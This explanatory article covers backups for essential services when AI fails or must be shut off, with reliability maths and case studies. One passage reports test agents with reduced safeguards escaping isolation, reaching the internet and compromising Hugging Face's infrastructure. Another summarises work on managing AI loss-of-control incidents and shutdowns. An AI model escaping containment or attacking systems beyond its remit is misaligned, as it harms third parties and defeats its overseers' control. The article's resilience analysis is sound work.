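# Backup systems that depend less on AI: keeping essential services running when AI fails or must be switched off

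## What a less AI-dependent backup is and why one is needed

A less AI-dependent backup is a set of people, equipment and procedures that can keep an essential service running when the artificial intelligence (AI) that normally helps deliver it fails, gives wrong answers or must be switched off. An essential service is one whose loss soon endangers life, health, safety or the economy, such as power, water, hospital care, emergency calls or payments. Operators of these services have long kept backups for power cuts and computer failures. AI adds new ways for a service to stop, and the backup itself can come to depend on AI through its software, its records and the habits of its staff.

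Medical note-taking makes a good first example because the backup is so simple. On 15 January 2025 a large academic health system gave more than 2,400 clinicians an "ambient scribe", software that listens to the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note in the electronic health record. The researchers behind *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) followed the launch. By 31 March, 1,223 clinicians had used the scribe, and it had played a part in 20.1% of visit notes. Of the 209 clinicians who answered a survey, 90.9% said they would be disappointed to lose it. (Only 22.1% of those surveyed answered, and people who liked the tool may have been keener to reply.)

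The *primary system* is whatever normally delivers the service. Here it is the scribe, the record software it writes into and the clinician who checks the draft. The *backup* is the same clinician typing the note herself. Having both gives the clinic *redundancy*, or more than one way to perform a function. It also gives some *diversity*, meaning the two ways differ, so one fault is less likely to disable both. A second scribe from another company would add redundancy but less diversity, since a noisy room or a dead internet connection would probably stop both scribes.

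Typing can still fail along with the scribe, because the typed note goes into the same electronic record as the drafted one, over the same hospital network. Anything that both the primary system and the backup need is a *shared dependency*, and when both fail from one cause, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. A backup is *independent* of a stated cause of failure in the primary system if that cause does not make the backup more likely to fail. Typing is independent of the scribe company's bankruptcy but not of a network fault, so a claim that a backup is independent can be checked only if it names the cause.

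A clinic that keeps keyboards in case its AI scribe fails and paper in case its network fails is practising *defence in depth*, which means having several layers of protection, arranged so that if one fails, the others still work. The term is also common in AI safety. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, applies it to one model's safeguards, which are each imperfect but together make the model very hard to misuse.

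Shared dependencies often go unnoticed until they fail. The Week's *Blackouts* recounts how a file at Cloudflare, a web security firm that many online services rely on, doubled in size, spread across the company's network and brought it down. ChatGPT, the New Jersey transit authority's app and Downdetector, a website people use to check for outages, all stopped working. A transit official who had planned to use Downdetector to diagnose an outage would have lost it at the same time as the app.

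A common cause can also be hard to show, even when it is easy to suspect. In the week after 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email, US flight departures, banking at JPMorgan Chase, Apple's cloud services and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) all failed. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called coincidence statistically improbable and suspected a shared vendor, update or dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent very unlikely but would not rule one out. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) collects official explanations that all differ: a server bug at Microsoft, overloaded old equipment in aviation, and a botched internal update at Apple. Findlay Whitelaw, of the security firm Exabeam, told the site that timing alone does not establish a common cause,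 which seems right.

### Four forms of AI dependence

AI dependence is how much a system needs AI for its operation, its construction and maintenance, its data, or its staff's work. These four forms need different remedies, and an operator who checks only whether AI runs the service will miss most of the dependence.

Dependence on AI is easiest to see when AI runs the service. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), written for the AI Now Institute, opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. She works a night shift she had asked not to work because, in a whole week, she could find nobody able to override the AI system that decides how many nurses work each shift, and which ones. If the hospital lost that system, somebody would have to draw up the roster by hand, and it is not obvious who would do that at an hour's notice.

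A system can also contain no AI and still depend on it for building or maintenance. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that, of the November outages, only the NSA's was publicly and explicitly linked to AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the agency was patching its software against a vulnerability found with heavy AI assistance. His account does not describe AI running the network, only repair work that coincided with the outage. Senator Mark Warner sees a general pattern in which AI finds flaws across enormous numbers of systems, their owners rush to patch them all at once, and the systems strain under the pace. If he is right, backup software is strained as much as primary software, because both need the same patches in the same week.

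Switching off an AI does not change the records it has already written. Susan spends part of her night checking AI summaries of a patient's chart and AI-generated orders for errors and suggesting corrections. If the hospital switched off every AI tool at midnight, a nurse working by hand at one o'clock would still be using those summaries and orders, including their mistakes.

The hardest form of AI dependence to measure is staff losing the ability to do the work unaided. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) describes hospitals adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. In a survey covered on 12 November 2026 in TechTarget's *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, physicians worried about the effect on trainees, but their worry does not show how much skill has been lost. The clinicians who would be disappointed to lose their scribe could presumably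 still write a note, but a doctor who trained with a scribe from the first day has no earlier way of working to go back to.

Each of these four forms comes in degrees, and a backup can seldom avoid all of them entirely. Infrastructure companies have for years bought commercial security software that uses AI to detect intruders, according to a 2024 workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Any backup connected to a network is probably already protected by such software. An operator who insisted on a backup with no AI anywhere in its history would have to give up most modern equipment and perhaps some protection against attack. The practical aim is a backup that depends *less* on AI, and in particular does not depend on the AI whose loss it is meant to cover.

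### How far AI already runs essential services

How much a backup has to do depends on what the AI does now. In advisory use, the AI produces a draft, a forecast or a warning, and nothing happens until a person acts on it. In control, the AI's output takes effect unless a person intervenes. One way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if nobody acts. A draft note from an AI scribe stays unsigned, while a roster made by AI comes into force and staff have to turn up for work. A scheduling tool that no one on the ward can override is therefore used for control, even though its vendor may describe it as decision support.

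Health care has the clearest figures, mostly on advisory use. HIT Consultant (2026), a health technology site, puts adoption at 68% for AI note-taking and 43% for AI that improves clinical documentation. Such figures usually count organisations that have the tool, not how much of their work uses it. In the health system described above, all 2,400 clinicians had access to the scribe in early 2025, but eleven weeks later about four in five notes were still written without it. Use has very likely grown since. The survey TechTarget covered found that physicians increasingly rely on AI for clinical insights as well as paperwork. In *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy* (Bruce, 2026), technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere explain which uses they still refuse.

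A hospital may be unable to cope without AI even if the AI only advises and a clinician reviews every output. Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital system, describes AI as becoming "the connective tissue of the organization" and hopes to use it to triage demand and smooth seasonal peaks. If that works, its hospitals will get through a bad flu season with their existing staff and beds because the AI spreads the load. Losing the AI during such a season would do the most harm, because staff would have no spare time to do the work by hand.

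There are fewer figures on AI use outside health care. According to CSET's report, infrastructure companies have long used AI to make predictions and spot anomalies, and agents (AI systems that carry out actions on a user's instruction) are the newer step. *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, calls AI increasingly essential to managing the energy grid and keeping transport safe. For banks and airlines, some of the evidence is about plans. Anthropic has announced an alliance with DXC Technology, a large IT services company, to build its Claude models into the systems those industries rely on. None of this evidence shows what percentage of power AI dispatches or what percentage of payments it clears.

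The November outages do not fill the gap either, because they show dependence on shared digital equipment but do not show that AI was running air traffic or payments. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports about 12,500 cancelled flights on the day of the nationwide ground stop. The Federal Aviation Administration blamed a flood of data from routers in Texas and Arkansas, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for the payments failure.

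### Four ways to lose the AI

An operator can lose the AI to an outage, silent degradation, harmful behaviour, compromise, or a deliberate shutdown by a supplier or government. A backup designed for one of these cases may be useless in another, mainly because the cases differ in who notices the problem and who decides to switch to the backup.

An outage is the easiest AI failure to notice, because the AI stops answering. Outages can affect several suppliers at the same time. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had disruptions on the morning of 3 September 2026, which lasted two to three hours according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. An AI service can also be running but of little use. On 12 November the Microsoft fault broke the connectors that feed customers' data to OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, as Protos noted, so part of the problem was with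 the data reaching the AI.

In silent degradation, a system keeps answering on time while its answers get worse, so monitoring that checks only whether it responds won't detect the problem. Hospitals already face this with ordinary software. Chief nursing informatics officers, who look after the digital systems nurses use, told Becker's Hospital Review that they worry less about plain downtime than about what happens to nursing care when those systems degrade. RNZ (2026), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported a mild case in which a hospital record system stayed available for four hours while some clinicians could not see notes that colleagues had just completed. Staff used their standard backup processes, and health officials said care continued safely. Neither example involves AI, and missing notes are easier to spot than subtly wrong ones. When an AI drafts plausible text, someone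 has to know the right answer well enough to see that the draft is wrong. Staff need the same knowledge to run the backup, so if they lose it, they can neither detect the failure nor work without the AI.

In cases of harmful behaviour or compromise, the AI still works, perhaps very well, but does something nobody wanted. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models with reduced safeguards. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. No essential service was involved, but the operator of one in a similar position would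 have to decide whether to switch off an AI that was still delivering the service, quite possibly before anyone could explain what was wrong. How long the operator takes to decide will depend a good deal on what happens to patients or customers once the AI is off.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The clearest case of a deliberate stop so far came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order under export-control rules to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

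Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and said all its other models would stay available. Users had very little warning. According to the headline of an Axios report cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

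According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company later said that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested the claim and found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. It objected that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. Anthropic is an interested party. Perez, writing independently,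 confirms the sequence of events and notes that the directive remains unpublished.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, on 30 June it lifted the controls, and on 1 July Anthropic restored access to both models. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait for those platforms to reconnect. Anthropic had also changed the service by adding a newly trained classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. An operator who had waited for the service to return would have needed to check that it still met their needs.

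The users lost access even though they had not misused the model and the software was not broken. The order did not cover the Americans among them, who lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign nationals. None of the users could restore access themselves, and for nineteen days they could not know when it would return.

It was still a mild test. The models had been public for three days, hardly long enough for a hospital to build its work around them, and anyone who could fall back on an older Anthropic model had an easy substitute. An order against a model in daily use for two years, or against all of one company's models, would be much harder to cope with.

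### Whether a society can afford to switch AI off

Backups are also needed for AI safety, because a society can safely switch off a dangerous AI system only if its essential services keep running without it. Gruetzemacher (2026) makes this argument in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* for incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

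Gruetzemacher sorts the measures for containing such an incident into three classes. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre, Class 1 measures restrict computing clusters, cloud regions or networks, and Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power. Roughly, a class of measure is warranted when the incident does more damage than the measure itself would. If hospitals and payments can run without AI, a shutdown does less damage, so it becomes worthwhile sooner. Gruetzemacher also claims that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable.

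The comparison of damages is hard to dispute. The claim about leaders is plausible, but it rests on reasoning rather than observed decisions. As Gruetzemacher notes, it also does not apply to automatic circuit-breakers, which work like stock exchange trading halts and need no one's authorisation. He also suggests that well-prepared societies would deter an AI system from attempting to take control. That depends on assumptions about how such a system would plan, but the argument for backups holds without it.

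The backup needed also depends on the scale of the outage. A hospital that can work from paper will get through the loss of a cloud region, but paper will not help it much if the power goes off across the country, which is why Gruetzemacher gives priority to food, medicines and redundancy in the power supply. Backups at single hospitals and banks therefore mostly make smaller shutdowns tolerable. They may do the most good there, if stopping a system early makes drastic measures unnecessary.

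One drawback of making shutdowns less disruptive is that mistaken shutdowns also become more likely to be authorised. If Anthropic's account is right, the June order was based on thin evidence. Nothing indicates, however, that the government issued it because it thought the disruption would be tolerable.

The more serious objection is that backups may make people more willing to deploy risky systems, a problem economists call moral hazard. A utility deciding whether to let an AI control its pumps will weigh the benefit against the chance of failure multiplied by the harm a failure would do. A backup reduces that harm, so the utility can accept a higher chance of failure and still find the AI worth using. The same reduction in harm makes it feasible to shut the AI down, so this benefit comes with at least some temptation to take more risk. There seems to be no published evidence on how strong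 that temptation is for AI in essential services.

This objection does not seem to be a reason to go without backups. First, the lack of backups does not appear to be holding anyone back. After the September outages, ITPro reported that Forrester analyst Charlie Dai was still telling companies to prepare fallback workflows instead of assuming that AI services would always be available. If organisations adopt AI at this pace without a fallback, withholding one does little to make them more cautious. Second, a backup replaces the service when the AI is gone but does nothing for the people an AI harms while it is running. An operator who approves a riskier system "because we have a backup" is wrong to treat the backup as protection against that harm. The objection is strongest where the backup exists only in a planning document, because the operator then takes on the extra risk with nothing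 to fall back on.

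## Why a backup can fail together with the system it backs up

Even when a backup is in place and staff know how to use it, it can fail at the same time as the primary system. A backup that breaks while the primary is working does no immediate harm, so how often both fail together matters most to the people who need the service.

### The product rule and the beta factor

A *demand* is an occasion when somebody needs the service, for example to write a note, clear a payment or process a flight plan. Suppose the primary system fails on 1 demand in 100 and the backup on 1 in 20. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is the product of the two chances, 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. By this product rule, even a rather poor backup makes the service fail one-twentieth as often.

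If a network fault or other shared cause can also stop both systems, with a probability of 0.002, the probability that both fail rises fivefold to about 0.0025, or once in 400 demands. Making the backup ten times more reliable, so that it fails on 1 demand in 200, lowers this only to about 0.00205. Halving the probability of the network fault instead would lower it to 0.0015. However, staff are likely to work on the backup's own failures, because they will see them 25 times as often as the network fault.

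Operators rarely know the probability of every shared cause. Engineers therefore often lump the causes together in a *beta factor*, written β, which is the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause that also disables its twin. For two identical units that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The βp term covers the shared causes, and the squared term is the product rule applied to the remaining failures. Because p is small, its square is far smaller, so βp makes up most of the total unless β is tiny.

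Most of the work on β comes from nuclear power. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces guidance on such failures back to a 1975 reactor safety study. A blog post, *Typical Common Cause*, cites generic values from a later US guideline, meant as a starting point for plants with no data of their own. By those values, β is at most 5.2% with 70% confidence and at most 18.1% with 95% confidence. For two units that each fail on 1 demand in 100, a β of 5.2% gives a joint failure probability of about 0.0006, and 18.1% gives about 0.0019. If the units failed independently, the probability would be 0.0001, so even the lower β makes a double failure about six times as likely.

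There seem to be no comparable values for AI systems and their backups, so an operator who used the nuclear industry's 5% would be guessing. β also suits identical units better than dissimilar ones. In the example above, the network fault accounts for a sixth of the primary's failures but only about 4% of the backup's, so it is unclear which share to call β. The risk handbook of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists the beta factor beside two more elaborate models. With any of the three, an analyst still needs to know what could make the units fail together, which is usually a common design, common hardware, or the same installers, maintenance or surroundings.

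### The UK air traffic control failure of 28 August 2023

For software faults, an identical copy has a β close to 100%. On 28 August 2023, for example, the main and standby flight-plan processors at Britain's air traffic control both stopped within about 20 seconds because of one flight plan. The fullest account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, set up.

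Controllers need to know which part of each aircraft's route lies in UK airspace. At NATS (En Route) plc, or NERL, a system called FPRSA-R extracts that part from the full flight plan. On 28 August it received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The plan complied with international rules. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added extra waypoints to it in the usual way.

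FPRSA-R found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then searched for the exit point. It rejected two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the original plan. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did include DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight therefore appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The standby took over at once, processed the same plan in the same way and disconnected too.

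NERL gave each of the two processors its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but both ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NERL and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the standby was mainly there for hardware faults and broken connections to other systems. The two processors may well have been independent for those kinds of failure, but nobody had designed the standby to survive a software fault.

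The fault had not shown up earlier because FPRSA-R had processed over 15 million plans without meeting this combination of waypoints. The standby failed the first time this fault stopped the main processor, and it would have done so every time. If each processor had failed independently on 1 plan in 15 million, both would have failed on the same plan only about once in 225 trillion plans.

Restarting did not help either. The system that feeds FPRSA-R kept the plan at the front of its queue and sent it again whenever the two reconnected. NERL's engineers called in the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure began, and the manufacturer estimated that it found the solution within half an hour. Meanwhile, staff entered flight data by hand, at about 60 plans an hour instead of the usual 700 to 800. The panel found no safety incidents directly due to the failure, but it estimated the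 total cost at £75 million to £100 million. The failure affected some 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled, according to Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*.

The panel asked NERL why the standby ran the same software as the main system. NERL answered that developing, integrating and assuring a second program would cost too much. It does use different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but neither NERL nor the manufacturer knew of any other air traffic service that did this for flight plans. The panel recommended that NERL review this policy and explain, with evidence, which of its systems have backups that run different software and which do not.

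A simpler precaution might also have worked. Frequentis Comsoft agreed in hindsight that the design should have prevented the standby from receiving a flight plan that had just stopped the main processor. NERL still defended the shutdown, arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many.

### Why separately built systems fail on the same demands

A program from another company might have handled the Paris flight correctly, but its programmers could easily have gone wrong on duplicate waypoint codes too. NERL had specified that FPRSA-R must cope with such codes, but the manufacturer's programmers left that logic out, partly because the code turned out to be more complex than they had expected.

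Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how such difficult demands affect redundancy. They considered all the programs that different teams might write to one specification. For each demand x, the difficulty θ(x) is the fraction of those programs that fail on it. The average of θ over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs, is μ, the failure probability of a randomly chosen program.

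Now pick two programs at random, written by teams that never spoke to each other. On a particular demand x, the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x), because once the demand is fixed, one team's mistake gives no information about the other's. The operator does not know which demand will come next, though, so the figure that matters is the average of θ² over all demands:

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

where E stands for that average. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs from one demand to another, is by definition E[θ²] − μ². Substituting gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

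P(both fail) = μ² + Var(θ)

The μ² term is the product rule's prediction. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand that can occur is equally hard. In practice some demands are harder than others, so programs written in complete isolation will fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

Suppose 90% of demands are easy, with a failure probability of 0.001, and 10% are hard, with a failure probability of 0.091. The average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01, so each program fails on 1 demand in 100. The chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091², or about 0.00083. The product rule gives 0.0001, which is too low by a factor of about eight.

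When the primary system fails, the demand it failed on is very probably a hard one, because hard demands make up only a tenth of all demands but cause 91% of the failures. The backup then faces the same demand, and its chance of failing is about 8%, although it has failed on only 1% of all demands. In a hospital, a patient with a rare disease and an incomplete medical record might be hard for an AI triage tool and also for the doctor who replaces it.

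Programs can fail together even when each is highly reliable. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a made-up example in which 99% of demands cause no program to fail. A single program fails with probability 0.0058, and both programs in a pair fail with probability 0.0037, so adding the second program helps very little. If the two failed independently, the probability of both failing would be about 0.00003.

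Adding more programs helps less when they tend to fail on the same demands. Eckhardt and Lee considered systems in which several programs vote and the majority wins. They assumed that each program fails on 2 demands in 10,000 and that some demands are harder than others, in a pattern they thought reasonable. Such a system needed 17 programs to get the failure probability below one in a billion, while five would have been enough if the programs failed independently. If some demands cause more than half of all programs to fail, extra voters can make the system worse, because the wrong answer becomes more likely to win on those demands.

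### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Eckhardt and Lee had to assume their patterns of difficulty because hardly any data existed. John Knight and Nancy Leveson supplied some in 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes their experiment, in which 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, wrote programs from the same specification. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to write a program that reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen geometrical conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

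The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million more random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such cases if the failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.5 against a threshold of 2.33.

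Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In the preliminary analysis, the common faults all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or classroom does not explain them. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

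Having a second program still helped a great deal. Going by the published counts, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while an average pair of the 27 programs failed together on about 13, or roughly 50 times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been nearly 2,000 times. The experiment is therefore a strong argument against using the product rule to calculate a backup's benefit, but not against having a backup.

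Supporters of multi-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students, criticized the experiment for years. They objected that students had written the programs as classwork without a disciplined method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a task solvable in 327 lines of code left little room for different designs. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance.

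Knight and Leveson answered each point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on an average of 7 cases in 10,000, a lower rate than any published for a UCLA experiment. The students had done their own testing before the 200 tests, which only decided which programs entered the study. UCLA's later programs were also small, and their 64-page specification prescribed so many of the algorithms that it left less room for diversity. UCLA had also counted identical faults, but quite different faults can make a system and its backup fail on the same case.

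The objections about students and small programs have some force, and nobody should assume that the tenfold excess of joint failures applies to a hospital or a power grid. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they tested. But it is hard to see why the demands on larger systems would be more equal in difficulty, as independence would require. According to the reply, a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities also found that failures were not independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) presents that work. Knight was a co-author, so the study was not a wholly outside check, but John Kelly, one of the critics, was also a co-author.

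Testing the combined system directly would avoid assuming independence, but it would take many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at the far lower failure rates that life-critical systems need.

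Multi-version programming has recently attracted new interest. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cost used to be the main obstacle, but language models have made it cheap to produce many programs from one specification. An operator could have a model write the backup software in an afternoon. If the same model also wrote the primary software, both programs would come from one population, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and the full variance would add to the probability that they fail together. Programs from two different AI models may also tend to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and colleagues thought θ(x) impossible to estimate in practice because it would take a great many programs. An engineer can now generate a thousand with a language model, run them all on the same demands and see where they fail together, although the result will hold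 only for that model and that way of prompting it.

### Why a backup of another kind helps

Eckhardt and Lee's formula is bleak because both programs come from the same population, so whatever is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. Suppose the primary comes from method A and the backup from method B, each with its own pattern of difficulty, θA(x) and θB(x). On a given demand the chance that both fail is now θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over demands gives

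P(both fail) = μA μB + Cov(θA, θB)

where μA and μB are the two average failure probabilities. The covariance has taken the place of the variance. It is positive if the two methods tend to find the same demands hard, zero if their difficulties are unrelated, and negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

The earlier figures show how much this can matter. Suppose each method fails on 1 demand in 100 overall and, as before, a tenth of demands are hard for each. We vary only how many of A's hard demands are also hard for B.

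| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | Covariance | Probability that both fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.000729 | 0.00083 |
| Half | 0.000324 | 0.00042 |
| One in ten (what chance would give) | 0 | 0.00010 |
| None | −0.000081 | 0.00002 |

Neither system gets any better from one row to the next, yet the joint failure probability falls by a factor of more than 40.

A different backup can therefore be worth having even if it is less reliable. For the primary that fails on 1 demand in 100, an equally reliable backup built the same way leaves a joint failure probability of 0.00083. A backup that fails on 1 demand in 20, but on demands unrelated to the ones the primary finds hard, leaves 0.0005. This is the formal case for backing up an AI with something other than another AI, such as a person with a checklist or a simple fixed rule. But with these figures, the unrelated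 backup loses its advantage once it fails on more than about 1 demand in 12. Littlewood and colleagues point out more generally that pairing a method with a very different but much weaker one can be less reliable than using the better method twice.

The covariance is as hard to measure as the variance. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify claiming negative covariance in a real application, and they warn that even for systems that work on different physical principles, a claim that failures are only weakly related needs positive evidence. These results are all averages over systems that might have been built, so a particular pair may do much better or worse. That difficulty is partly why Littlewood and John Rushby later argued for backups simple enough to have a real chance of containing no faults.

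A backup will nearly always share some causes of failure with the system it backs up. Unlike an AI scribe, a clinician typing her own notes gets tired at the end of a long clinic, but both will record the wrong medicine if a confused patient names the wrong one.

The formula also assumes that the backup faces the same demands as the primary would have, but a breakdown can make the backup's work harder. NERL also had a manual backup, staff who typed in flight plans, and the duplicate DVL code did not stop them. But they had only seven terminals, meant for correcting the few plans that the automatic system rejected. Airlines also change their flight plans more often during disruption as they look for other routes and times, so staff have more to type just when they must enter every plan by hand.

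NERL told the CAA panel that matching 80% of the automatic system's capacity by hand would require about 200 more staff in the busiest seven months of the year and cost £10.75 million annually. NERL also said it would cause more typing errors than it considered safe. The panel accepted that a full manual replacement was not justified. It recommended that NERL look for smaller changes that would keep as many flights as possible moving for as long as possible before restrictions become necessary.

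## Deciding what the backup must deliver

To follow the panel's advice to keep as many flights as possible moving, NERL first has to work out how many that is. Anyone planning a backup must also set a *minimum service*, the reduced level of service that the operator must maintain while the primary system is out of use. The planner has to decide which outputs must continue, at what level, how soon after the primary system stops and for how long. Without those decisions, nobody can tell whether a backup is good enough or how many people it needs.

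Many plans seem to skip this step. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written down how to recover*, writes that most business continuity plans list whom to call and where the backup copies are, but not which parts of the business to restore first or how the company will operate in the weeks before everything is back. This is a technology adviser's impression, not a survey finding. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre evidently saw a need too, since its July 2026 recovery guidance has a separate stage for reaching "minimum viable operations".

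It helps to list the outputs people need instead of the systems that produce them. For example, the next clinician to see a patient needs to know the diagnosis, the medicines and what to watch for. A clinic that has lost its AI scribe could provide that with three typed lines per patient and leave the full notes until later. Restoring full note-taking without the scribe would take far more staff time.

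### How the length of the loss changes the answer

In the AI Now Institute's example, a hospital uses an AI to decide which nurses work each shift. If that AI stopped for three hours, the current roster would still stand. The backup would only have to replace anyone who called in sick, which a senior nurse could do with a phone list. She would have to start within minutes, because the ward can't stay short-staffed until the AI is working again.

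If the supplier withdraws the AI for nineteen days, as long as users were without Fable 5, a two-week roster will run out. Somebody will then have to draw up the next one by hand for every ward, using records of leave, contracts and qualifications. The hospital has several days to prepare, but the job is far bigger than filling a few gaps.

Suppose instead that the hospital loses trust in the AI because it has been assigning too few nurses to the sickest patients, and nobody knows when it will be safe to use. The AI made the existing roster, so staff cannot rely on it while they prepare a new one, and they have to check tonight's shifts first. They also cannot plan for a date when the AI comes back. Nurses might put up with a crude roster of fixed teams and fixed shifts for three weeks, but some would probably resign if it lasted a year. At some point the hospital has to stop waiting and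 pay for a permanent replacement, and it is easier to choose that date in advance.

A backup can therefore work for one length of loss and fail for another. The phone list is no use after two weeks, while a team that needs four days to produce a roster cannot supply one tonight. Operators also seldom know at the start how long a loss will last, and the users of Fable 5 did not. It seems safest to plan the first hours so that staff can carry on into the following weeks without starting again.

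### Shelby's AI Resilience Framework

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) adapts a method for making these decisions about AI from rules that UK financial regulators already apply. A firm must identify its important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, meaning the most disruption it can accept. It must then show that it can stay within that tolerance in severe but plausible conditions. Shelby argues that firms check whether their AI is accurate, fair and well documented, but often do not check whether the service would keep running without it. Separate teams tend to handle the two questions, and they rarely share a register.

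The firm first lists every AI component that each important service relies on, whether the firm built it, bought it inside another product or rents it from a model provider. Shelby warns that such lists are often incomplete, because a vendor or a project team can add AI without anyone updating the list.

The firm then rates each component for criticality, or how badly its failure would damage the service, and for substitutability. A component is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and time. It is *degradable* if the service could switch to a manual process, a set of fixed rules or some other reduced path and stay within its impact tolerance. It is *irreducible* if there is no viable fallback. The two ratings together give four tiers:

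| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Inform the board, seek assurance from the provider, plan an exit and try to create a substitute |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI and rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain and monitor it, and watch for its spread into critical services |
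| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply standard monitoring and change control |

Shelby does not name a tier for a component that is degradable but of low criticality, though Tier 4 seems the natural place.

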